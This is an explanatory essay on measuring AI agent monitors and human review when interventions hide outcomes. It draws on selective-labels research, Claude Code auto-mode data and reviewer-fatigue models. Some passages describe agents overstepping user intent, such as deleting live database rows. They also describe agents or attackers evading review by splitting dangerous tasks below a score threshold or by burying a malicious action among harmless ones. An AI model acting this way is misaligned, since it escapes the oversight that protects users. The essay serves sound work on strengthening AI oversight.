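*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for data in which a decision hides some of the outcomes. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

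*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. D'Amour could test a model that was stricter than the loan officers, because the company had repayment records for loans that the officers had approved and the model would have refused. When the officers refused an application that the model would have approved, the company had no repayment record to check.

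The equivalent for a monitor is a new version that flags different cases from the old one. If the new version flags a case that nobody reviewed, developers can check the log to see whether harm followed. But they can't tell from the log whether it would have been safe to clear a case that reviewers stopped, so they can't check the new version's decision to clear it. Developers often replace a monitor to reduce false alarms, which is the improvement that is hardest to confirm from their logs.

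A developer first has to choose the estimand, the quantity the score should estimate. Ordinary training on a log estimates P(Y = 1 | x), the risk under past decisions. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, argue for the harm score instead, which estimates the risk under no intervention. Y(0), the outcome under no intervention, should then also replace the observed outcome Y in the formulas for precision, recall and calibration.

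Coston and colleagues studied child abuse hotlines, where staff decide which calls to investigate. An investigation can change whether anyone reports the family again within six months, so a model that correctly predicts what would happen without one will seem inaccurate for families that an investigation helped.

### Accurate predictions that make outcomes worse

A monitor can also look good because its interventions do damage. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients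 who would benefit most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 80 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months, and the model's AUROC for predicting survival is 0.66. Without radiotherapy, only 30 patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so 20 more patients die. The AUROC still rises to 0.75, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

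Monitors usually direct interventions to high-risk cases instead, but a helpful intervention can still make a monitor look worse, and a harmful one can make it look better. In the example with 1,000 cases, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.63 because review worked. Suppose reviewers had instead interrupted agents at bad moments and raised the harms among flagged cases from 50 to 70. In the log, precision would then be 70%, recall 80% and AUROC 0.88. A developer who relied on these measures would keep the harmful system and withdraw the useful one.

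van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when a change in AUROC shows whether a model has helped or harmed. If nobody received the intervention before and high-risk cases receive it now, a rise means harm and a fall means benefit. If everybody received it before, the meanings are reversed. The proof assumes that cases fall into two groups, that everyone previously received the same treatment, and that the mix of cases stays the same. With real monitors, AUROC can also fall because agents have changed, so a fall isn't proof that review works.

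Calibration can also mislead once people act on a monitor's scores. Suppose half of the cases scored 0.50 ended in harm before people began reviewing them. If half still do afterwards, the reviews have not reduced harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated to observed outcomes after deployment only if it changes no treatment decisions or changes them only where treatment has no effect. They criticise American and European guidance on medical AI for focusing on predictive performance after deployment.

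### Alarms before and after treatment begins

The timing of an alarm affects how a developer should count it. Hospitals commonly use alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) discuss one such alert, TREWS, in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. TREWS estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care, and it reduced deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics.

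Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. An alert fires for 40 of them before a doctor orders antibiotics, for 45 only after the order, and never for the other 15. Counting every alert gives a recall of 85%, but only 40% of the patients had an alert that could have prompted the treatment. The later alerts may just reflect the doctor's suspicion, because the model's input includes the order in the patient's record.

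The early alerts have the opposite problem. If 25 of those 40 patients recover quickly because they received antibiotics, the log may record their alerts as false alarms. An evaluation therefore has to separate alerts that came before treatment from those that came after it started, then estimate what would have happened to the patients with early alerts if nobody had treated them.

When a monitor reads a finished agent session, the transcript may include an error message from another safeguard that already blocked the agent, which makes the session easy to flag. A developer can check for this by cutting each transcript just before the first intervention and having the monitor score what remains.

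Repeated alarms also complicate testing. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) examines hospital models that update a patient's score every hour or so. Suppose a developer tests a similar monitor on old agent runs that nobody interrupted, and it flags one run at steps 5, 9 and 12. In use, a reviewer would step in at step 5, so steps 9 and 12 might never happen. Counting all three alarms would misstate both the reviewer's workload and the monitor's accuracy.

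One solution is to count only the first alarm in each run. This gives the right number of alarms if reviewers ignore later ones. The number of runs in which the first alarm comes before a harm is then an upper limit on how many harms the alarms could prevent. Schuler and colleagues reject another common method, which tests a model a fixed number of days before each bad outcome, because nobody using the model would know in advance when the outcome will occur.

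### What ordinary logs can reveal

The simplest remedy is to test the monitor only on unreviewed cases, where the log records Y(0), but this fails if people review every flagged case, because the unreviewed cases then contain no alarms. In the original example, recall would be 0 out of 18 and precision would be undefined.

The method works better if some flagged cases go unreviewed. Suppose reviewers run out of time and leave 20 of the 100 flagged cases unreviewed, and 10 of those 20 end in harm. If the 20 are typical, each represents five flagged cases, so an estimated 50 of the 100 would end in harm if none were reviewed. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting because each case's weight is 1 divided by its chance of going unreviewed.

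Suppose instead that reviewers left alone the 20 cases that looked safest, and only 4 ended in harm. The same calculation gives 20 harms and a precision of 20%. That estimate can be corrected only if the log records whatever made those cases look safe.

Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust estimate, which adds a prediction model to the weights. Let m(x) be the predicted risk without review and u(x) the chance that a case goes unreviewed. U is 1 for unreviewed cases and 0 for reviewed ones. Each case's estimated outcome without review is:

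- m(x) + [U/u(x)] × [Y − m(x)]

Suppose the model gives all 100 flagged cases a risk of 0.40. Among the 20 unreviewed cases, it predicts 8 harms but 10 occur. Dividing the 2 harms it missed by 0.20, the share of cases left unreviewed, adds 10 to the model's total of 40, which gives the correct answer of 50. If the model had been right, the corrections would have averaged zero even if the weights were slightly wrong.

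All these methods fail if software sends every case above a threshold to review, because u(x) is then zero for those cases and their weights are infinite. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often fail with selective labels even when the data include every factor behind the decisions.

Developers can use differences between reviewers to test a monitor when the reviewers' reasons are missing from the log. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method for this called contraction. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 similar flagged cases. The lenient reviewer stops 10 and releases 90, of which 18 end in harm. The strict reviewer stops 30 and releases 70, of which 10 end in harm. The developer then uses the monitor's scores to pick the 20 riskiest cases among the lenient reviewer's 90. If 12 of those 20 ended in harm, stopping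 them would have left 6 harms among 70 released cases, fewer than the strict reviewer's 10.

The calculation uses only outcomes in the log, but it requires the two reviewers' cases to be comparable, which random assignment would ensure. It also can't test a monitor that would release more cases than the most lenient reviewer did.

### Watching for changes at each score

A developer may only want to know whether a monitor has become less accurate since its launch. Feng and colleagues show that the developer can find this out from unreviewed cases by comparing cases with similar scores. They call this approach "monitoring conditional performance".

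Suppose 1,000 cases have a score of 0.20, and 400 go unreviewed. If the monitor is calibrated, about 80 of those 400 should end in harm. If 120 do, the score is probably out of date. If reviewers become busier or trust the monitor more, the number of unreviewed cases with this score may change, but the expected harm rate among them stays at 20%. The error rate across unreviewed cases of all scores would change, because the mix of scores would be different.

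The comparison is valid if reviewers choose among cases with the same score for reasons unrelated to the risk of harm. It can also work if their choices bias the result by a constant amount. Suppose reviewers always pick the riskiest of the cases scored 0.20, so that 15% of the rest end in harm. If that figure rises to 22%, the underlying risk has risen by 7 points, provided the reviewers' choices still lower the rate by 5 points.

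Feng and colleagues' conditional method keeps a running total of evidence that the relationship between scores and outcomes has changed, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In simulations, they varied how closely doctors followed the model. When doctors trusted it most, a method based on inverse weights never detected the decline in accuracy, because too few high-risk patients had gone untreated. This happened even though the researchers gave that method the true probabilities of treatment. The conditional method also took longer to detect a decline as trust increased.

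The researchers then tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the method raised an alarm in late 2020. The researchers suggested several possible causes, including changes in the use of anti-nausea drugs and in which patients had surgery during the pandemic. The method can detect a change without showing its cause, and it has no usable data at risk scores where everyone receives the intervention.

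### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

A strict threshold rules out weighting, but a developer can still compare cases just above and just below it, as in the tests of deferral described earlier. Suppose people review every case that scores above 0.30. Of 200 cases just below the threshold, 58 (29%) end in harm, compared with 12 (6%) of 200 just above it. The two groups should have had almost the same risk without review, so review seems to have lowered the risk by about 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 16 to 30.

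This design, called regression discontinuity, assumes that risk without review changes smoothly around the threshold. The assumption fails if another safeguard switches on at the same score. It can also fail if agents learn the threshold. If an agent split a dangerous task into small steps to stay below 0.30, the cases just below the threshold would be unusually dangerous, and review would look more effective than it is.

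The result applies only near the threshold, so it is more useful to a developer for deciding whether to move the threshold than for judging how well the monitor handles its most serious alarms.

### Randomised holdouts

A randomised holdout leaves a small random share of flagged cases without the intervention. The developer sets each case's chance of going unreviewed, so nobody has to guess why reviewers skipped it. If the developer holds out 10 of the 100 flagged cases in the original example, about 5 will end in harm. Each held-out case represents ten flagged cases, so the estimate is again 50 harms.

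Ten held-out cases give a very rough estimate of precision. If 5 end in harm, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81%. With 100 held-out cases, the interval would be roughly 40% to 60%, but at the same rate 50 cases would end in harm, and review would have prevented 40 of those.

The chance of being held out can vary with the score. A developer might hold out 20% of cases near the threshold and 1% of those with the highest scores, then weight the held-out cases by 5 and 100. Holding out fewer of the highest-scoring cases limits the harm, but a single bad outcome among them would count as 100, so the estimate would be very noisy.

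In *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared randomised treatment with ordinary practice in simulations of a nausea model. Randomising sped up detection of changes in patients' risk with treatment but slowed detection of changes in their risk without it. The slowdown occurred because ordinary practice left more patients untreated, and so provided more data on them. For an AI monitor, a holdout is likely to add the most information at high scores, where almost every case would otherwise go to review.

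A developer can reduce the number of held-out cases by also using outcomes from the reviewed ones. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2026), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, do this with data from randomised trials. They estimate what the treated cases would have looked like without treatment in two ways, then average the results:

- **From the predicted risk:** A treated case with a 70% risk of harm without treatment counts as 0.7 of a harmful case and 0.3 of a harmless one.
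- **From the outcome and the predicted effect:** A treated case that ended safely, with an effect score of 0.40, counts as 0.4 of a harmful case and 0.6 of a harmless one. If it ended in harm, it counts as 1.4 harmful cases and −0.4 harmless ones.

The negative weights give the right totals, though they look odd. In the original example, each of the 100 flagged cases has an effect score of 0.40, which makes 40 prevented harms. Adding the 10 observed harms gives 50.

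Chen and colleagues tested the method on a trial with 1,518 hospital patients, some of whom received phone calls after going home. They wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than the hospital's existing index. They needed a trial of over 1,000 people for an 80% chance of a significant result when they used only patients who received no calls, but 200 people were enough with the reweighted data. This reduction depends on good estimates of risk and of the intervention's effect, which may be harder to obtain when harm is rare.

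Averaging the AUROCs of the treated and untreated groups also reduced the number needed, to about 500, but this method is biased. If a model gives high scores to patients whom the intervention helps, those patients look like false alarms in the treated group. The average can therefore favour a model that finds unpreventable harms over one that finds preventable harms.

### Randomising whether reviewers see the score

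A developer can also leave every decision to people and randomise whether they see the monitor's score. The Utah bail trial and the earlier Wisconsin trial used this design. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a developer can use it to learn how a score changes people's mistakes, even though many of those mistakes can't be observed.

Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 similar cases with the score and 1,000 without it:

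| | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases stopped | 120 | 100 |
| Cases released that ended in harm | 20 | 30 |
| Cases released that ended safely | 860 | 870 |

Nobody knows how many of the stopped cases were harmless, but because cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain the same number that would be harmless if released. Reviewers with the score released 10 fewer of these harmless cases, so they must have stopped 10 more. The score therefore led to 10 fewer missed harms and 10 more needless interventions.

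Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. D'Amour points out that the calculation requires only the number of cases people release and the number of those that end badly, and organisations often track both already.

In Wisconsin, showing the judge the risk assessment didn't significantly change either kind of mistake across 1,891 first arrests. The design requires the score to affect outcomes only through the decision, so defendants must not change their behaviour because the judge saw the score. It also requires cases not to influence each other. This could fail with AI monitors, because a reviewer who sees scores for half the cases may learn what a high-scoring case looks like and apply that to the other half.

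The same trial can't fully test an automatic rule that replaces the reviewers, because nobody sees what would happen in cases that the reviewers stopped but the rule would release. Suppose these are 3% of all cases, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Compared with the reviewers' error rate, these cases would raise the rule's by 3 percentage points if all of them would end in harm, and lower it by 3 if none would. The comparison therefore has a 6-point range of uncertainty, however large the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by combining data from both groups.

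Hiding the score isn't enough if the monitor also decides which cases people see. A developer would then have to randomise the whole system by group instead of by case, for example by giving it to some teams and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial the best way to show that a prediction model is safe to use. It measures the outcomes that matter, but it needs many teams and can test the monitor and its reviewers only together.

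### Testing an effect score

A developer can test an effect score by using it to rank the cases in a randomised trial, then measuring the effect of review at different points in the ranking. AUROC can't test the score because the developer can't observe how much review changed the outcome of any single case.

Suppose a developer randomly sends half of 400 flagged cases to review. Four types of case each make up a quarter of the total:

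| Type of case | Harms in 50 unreviewed cases | Harms in 50 reviewed cases | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 20 | 8 | 0.24 |
| Payments | 15 | 9 | 0.12 |
| Email | 25 | 23 | 0.04 |
| Search | 10 | 10 | 0.00 |

An effect score that works well ranks the types in the order of the table. A harm score that works well puts email first, followed by database, payments and search. A Qini curve plots how many harms a team would prevent by reviewing more and more cases in the order of a ranking. Each point is the number of cases reviewed multiplied by the average measured effect among them:

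| Cases reviewed | By effect score | By harm score | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 4 | 10 |
| 200 | 36 | 28 | 20 |
| 300 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All rankings end at the same point because the order doesn't matter once people review everything. A ranking's Qini score is the area between its curve and the random line. The same test works for harm scores, so a developer can compare them directly with scores that predict the effect of intervening. In this example, the harm score does worse than chance if the team has time for only 100 reviews, but better if it has time for 200.

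Rank-weighted treatment effects summarise the ranking in one number. For each share q of the ranking, starting from the top, the developer calculates:

- gain(q) = average effect in the top share q − average effect in all cases

For the effect score, the gains at a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of the cases are 0.14, 0.08, 0.03 and 0. For the harm score, they are −0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and 0. Averaging these equally gives 0.063 for the effect score and 0.003 for the harm score. Multiplying each gain by q, the fraction of cases, before averaging corresponds to the area on a Qini curve and gives 0.025 for the effect score and 0.0075 for the harm score. Equal weights emphasize the top of the ranking more, so they suit a team that can review only a few cases.

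These measures can be very uncertain. With 50 cases on each side, the 95% interval for the database effect of 0.24 runs from about 0.07 to 0.41. The developer also has to use cases that were not used to train the score, to avoid the "winner's curse".

A developer needs some unreviewed cases of every kind to test a harm score, and some reviewed cases of every kind as well to test an effect score. Once a team uses an effect score to choose which cases to review, it no longer sees what happens to high-ranked cases without review or to low-ranked cases with it. If the team then hires someone who is good at reviewing emails, the effect score can't reflect the improvement while emails stay at the bottom of the queue. The team could detect the improvement by reviewing a few low-ranked cases chosen at random.

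### The ethics of leaving flagged cases alone

A holdout means deliberately ignoring some warnings. In the original example, holding out 10 flagged cases leads to about 4 harms that review would have prevented. The people harmed may be outsiders who never agreed to take part, and the benefit of a better monitor goes mostly to others.

The argument for accepting the harms a holdout allows is that an untested monitor can do more damage. Retraining on the misleading log caused about 30 extra harms in the next 1,000 cases. If harms are simply added up, a holdout that prevented such a mistake would have been justified even though it allowed 4 harms. Someone who thinks a developer owes protection to each person it knows to be in danger could still object.

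The objection is weaker when reviewers can't reach every flagged case. If a team has time for 100 of 150 flagged cases, 50 will go unreviewed whatever it does. Choosing by lottery among cases with similar scores leaves no more cases unreviewed and provides a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues note that a trial can also keep the number of interventions and the staff's workload the same, whereas pausing a programme to test its model leaves staff without their normal work.

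Whether randomising is defensible also depends on how severe the harm is. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals may be willing to randomise anti-nausea drugs because nausea after surgery isn't life-threatening. The readmission trial randomised phone calls that the hospital already made, and the University of Michigan's review board classed it as quality improvement and waived the need for patients' consent. Withholding intervention from an agent that seems about to publish medical records would be much harder to defend.

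Randomising reviews only near the threshold causes far less harm than withholding them from flagged cases at random. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and review prevents 80% of harms. Taking reviews away from ten cases scored 0.32 and giving them to ten scored 0.28 would cause an expected 0.32 extra harms, compared with 4 if ten typical flagged cases went unreviewed. The number of reviews stays the same. As with comparisons on either side of the threshold, the test provides little evidence about cases with the highest scores.

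Developers can also randomise which of two monitors chooses cases for review, as Schuler and colleagues suggest for hospital alerts. Every case then has some protection, and the trial shows which monitor leads to fewer harms. A case that both monitors flag always goes to review, so reviewers still see the clearest warnings. For slow and reversible harms, a developer could delay a random share of reviews by an hour instead of cancelling them, and see what happens in the meantime.

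None of these safer designs shows what would have happened after the most serious alarms if no one had intervened. Replay branching can help if the developer has an exact copy of the system. Otherwise, reviewers can record what they think a stopped action would have done. Their judgments may be reliable for a command that would plainly have deleted a database, but much less so when the harm depends on how other people would have responded. Reviewers may also overestimate the danger, because each prevented harm helps justify their decision to step in.

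## What human reviewers change once a case reaches them

A reviewer can approve a dangerous action or stop a harmless one, so the same flagged case may be worth reviewing for one team and not for another. Let p be the harm score, s the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful case, and L the loss that stopping it avoids. Let w be the chance that the reviewer wrongly stops a harmless case, D the cost of doing so, and c the cost of the reviewer's attention. Then:

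- value of review = p × s × L − (1 − p) × w × D − c

Suppose a command has a 10% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, a needless stop costs $100 in lost work, and a review costs $50. If the reviewer stops 80% of harmful commands and 5% of harmless ones, the review prevents an expected $400 in harm and causes an expected $4.50 in lost work, for a net gain of about $345 after the $50 fee. If the reviewer stops only 10% of harmful commands and still stops 5% of harmless ones, the review loses about $5 on average.

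### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, an automated classifier checks actions instead of the user. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concerned safe commands, so that figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

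A controlled study measured carelessness more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The classifier judged the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
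| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, the testers stopped only 6, or 5%. Asking a person to check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop doesn't show that individual testers got worse as they tired. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

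The study has other limits. Testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, or less careful because none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic reports how often they stopped dangerous commands but not how often they stopped harmless ones, so the study gives a value for s but not for w. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the results because it was launching a product.

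Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

### The classifier's own mistakes

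An engineering report from March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives error rates for an earlier version of the classifier:

| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed a dangerous action | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed a dangerous action | 5.7% |

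The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A wrongly blocked action usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action, and advised against using it in place of careful review on high-stakes systems.

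Outside tests produced much worse results than Anthropic's. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear goal but an ambiguous scope or level of risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because it doesn't check edits to files inside the project, which made up over a third of the actions. But the classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check, and it blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because their test cases were harder.

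*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 682 coding tasks in which an agent could easily cause a specific harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. This comparison is a weaker test of Anthropic's product because the researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier and used different software for the runs without approval.

The classifier's s therefore ranges from about 30% on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests to 94% on the synthetic leaks. A developer can't apply one published figure to every kind of case.

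### A perfect harm score and an inattentive reviewer

If 100 of 10,000 commands would cause harm, a perfect harm score would send exactly those 100 to a reviewer. A reviewer who stopped harmful commands as often as Anthropic's testers did would stop about 14 of them, or about 5 at the rate for long sessions. A much worse score that flagged only 30 of the 100 would prevent more harm if its reviewer stopped 60% of them, or 18 commands.

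When p is 1, every reviewed command is harmful, so the formula has no term for needless stops. If each harm costs $5,000 and each review costs $50, a review by someone who stops 13.6% of harmful commands is worth 0.136 × $5,000 − $50, or $630. If the reviewer stopped all of them, the review would be worth $4,950. Improving the harm score can't close that gap, because the score is already perfect.

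*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar situation with everyday tasks. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task. For one group, a model decided which actions to refer to the person. It referred all 7, plus 3 that the task required, and people approved 46% of the 7 that went beyond the task. A group that had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of those 7. Reducing prompts from 18 to 10 therefore didn't make people noticeably stricter, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

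A low stopping rate can change which cases should be reviewed first only if the rate differs between cases, as it did in Yan's experiment. In the group with model referrals, 70% of people stopped the assistant from posting publicly that the user was travelling, but only 16% stopped it from phoning the airport without being asked. If a reviewer's stopping rates for harmful posts and calls differed that much, a call would have to be more than four times as likely as a post to cause the same loss before it should be reviewed first.

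### When more flags make review less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. If the decline starts after 25 reviews, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this model to 125 hand-labelled agent actions and varied how many of them went to the reviewer:

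| Reviews before the decline | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These simulated results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire. They show how more review could let more danger through, but Turan didn't measure whether real reviewers behave this way. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

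Some experimental evidence supports reviewing fewer cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only selected cases, rather than all of them, improved detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Whether extra flags do damage depends partly on the order of review. Suppose 50 flagged commands include 10 harmful ones, and lowering the threshold adds 50 flags with only 2 more. As a rough version of Anthropic's figures, suppose the reviewer stops 17% of harmful commands in the first 50 reviews and 5% in the next 50:

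| | Harmful commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Only the original 50 flags | 1.7 |
| All 100 flags, in random order | 1.3 |
| All 100 flags, original 50 first | 1.8 |

A team working through a ranked queue can leave the weaker flags for last, so that tiredness affects the cases where it matters least. Someone answering prompts while an agent works can't do this, because they have to handle each prompt as it arrives.

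Turan simulated an attacker who tries to get one malicious action past the reviewer by hiding it among harmless ones. When the monitor sent 88% of routine actions to review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, so reviewers stop none of the later cases in those sessions.

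### Waiting for a reviewer

Even reviewers who never tire can fall behind, because with almost no spare time they can't catch up after a busy spell. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its moderation queues. In one example, a proposed reassignment of work increased the workload by only about 3% and raised the share of time reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, but the average time to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

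A long wait changes the value of reviewing an agent's action. Jarmak points out that if the agent keeps working, a rejection may arrive after later actions have taken effect. If everything stops until the reviewer decides, one unclear case can hold up a lot of harmless work. In the formula, the first problem lowers L, and the second adds a cost even when the reviewer decides correctly.

Lykouris and Weng propose a content moderation rule that accounts for congestion. A post joins the review queue only if the weighted loss that a review would avoid exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. That number is a proxy for the delay the new post would cause. The standard for review therefore rises as reviewers get busier. A fixed threshold can overload them on one day and leave them idle on another.

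The queue also affects what the model learns, because only reviewed posts receive labels, and the labels come late when the queue is long. Suppose the model wrongly removes a type of harmless post. If the queue admits posts only for the immediate benefit of reviewing them, reviewers may see too few of that type to correct the mistake. Lykouris and Weng therefore prioritize one post at a time from a type the model may be misclassifying, so that the post's label can improve later decisions.

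Reviewers' labels can also be wrong. If a developer used the decisions of Anthropic's testers as labels, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would count as safe. A monitor trained on those labels would learn not to flag such commands.

### How one flag affects the others

Suppose a reviewer tires as in Turan's model, starting after 25 reviews. A developer is deciding whether to flag a case that would be the reviewer's 30th. The case has a 3% chance of ending in harm, and 20 cases with a 10% chance each would follow it.

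- Harm prevented in the new case: 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027
- Extra harm in the later cases: 20 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.04

The reviewer would stop the new case 90% of the time if it were harmful, but flagging it would push each later case one place back and make the reviewer 2 percentage points less likely to stop it. The flag therefore causes more harm than it prevents. If only five cases followed, the extra harm would be 0.01 and the flag would be worthwhile. In general:

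- net value of a flag = value of reviewing the case − value lost in the rest of the queue

An ordinary effect score estimates only how review would change the case being reviewed, on the assumption that reviewing one case has no effect on any other. A developer who flags every case with a positive score could therefore overload the reviewers, even if every score is accurate.

Longer reviews leave less time for other cases. In ten minutes, a reviewer could complete one review that prevents 0.2 harms, or ten one-minute reviews that prevent 0.05 each, for a total of 0.5. Makhijani and colleagues therefore measure the value of a review relative to the time it takes.

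Congestion can also distort the trials that a developer would use to learn effect scores. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) analyses programmes in which a limited number of staff help people when they need it. In one Kenyan programme, support workers contact tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. In the researchers' model, adding patients without adding staff eventually reduces the average effect, because patients wait longer for help. Once a trial passes a certain size, enrolling more patients can make it less likely to detect the effect.

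If a monitor's estimates of the effect of human review come from a period when each reviewer handled 20 cases a day, they may be far too high once each handles 200. Boutilier and colleagues recommend that trials report how quickly people received help. A developer could record how long each case waits for review and measure the effects again if the queue grows.

### Improving the review

A defender of harm scores can reply that if reviewers rarely stop a dangerous kind of action, the review is at fault and should be fixed, while those cases stay at the top of the queue. If reviewers miss most harmful database commands, for example, an effect score will move those commands down the queue, and reviewers will get even less practice with them.

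Experiments suggest that better information can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent, half of them malicious. Some volunteers saw a short description of the action. Others saw the user's original instructions, the history of the file involved and the combined consequence of the agent's steps:

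| | Short description | Full screen |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped (s) | 45% | 76% |
| Harmless requests stopped (w) | 8% | 14% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from having more facts. Volunteers who saw the same facts in a plain log stopped 68% of harmful requests, and the difference between the log and the full screen could be due to chance.

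The short description is sometimes the better choice. Compared with it, the full screen raises s by 31 percentage points and w by about 6. If only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a missed harm would have to be about 190 times as bad as a needless stop for the full screen to be worth using, even before counting the extra review time. That time matters most when reviewers can't finish the queue. If one request in ten is harmful and all look equally risky, reviewers stop about 10 harmful requests an hour with the short description and about 8 with the full screen. The full screen does better if reviewers can finish the queue either way, or if a good harm score puts most of the harmful requests near the top.

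Wu and colleagues helped an automated approver block fewer harmless commands and prevent more harm. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment, shows the approver a record of what changed, and undoes the changes if the approver blocks the command. They tested it on commands that called a harmful tool and on identical commands that called a harmless one. Without the record, the approver blocked 62% of the harmless versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the record, those figures fell to 1% and 7.8%. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, such as an email.

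Reviewers may also need a reason to use the information. Jarmak describes a 199-person experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when the procedure forced them to think for themselves first, while explanations alone didn't help. But participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings, so a company that judges its review process by user satisfaction may remove its most effective steps.

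Harm scores are a good guide to what a developer should fix, but they aren't enough to decide which cases to review until the fix is ready. Suppose database commands have a 40% chance of harm and reviewers stop 10% of the harmful ones, while emails have a 10% chance of harm and reviewers stop 80% of the harmful ones. Each review then prevents an average of 0.04 harms for database commands and 0.08 for emails, so emails should come first. If a better review screen helped reviewers stop 70% of harmful database commands, each review of a command would prevent an average of 0.28 harms, and database commands should come first.

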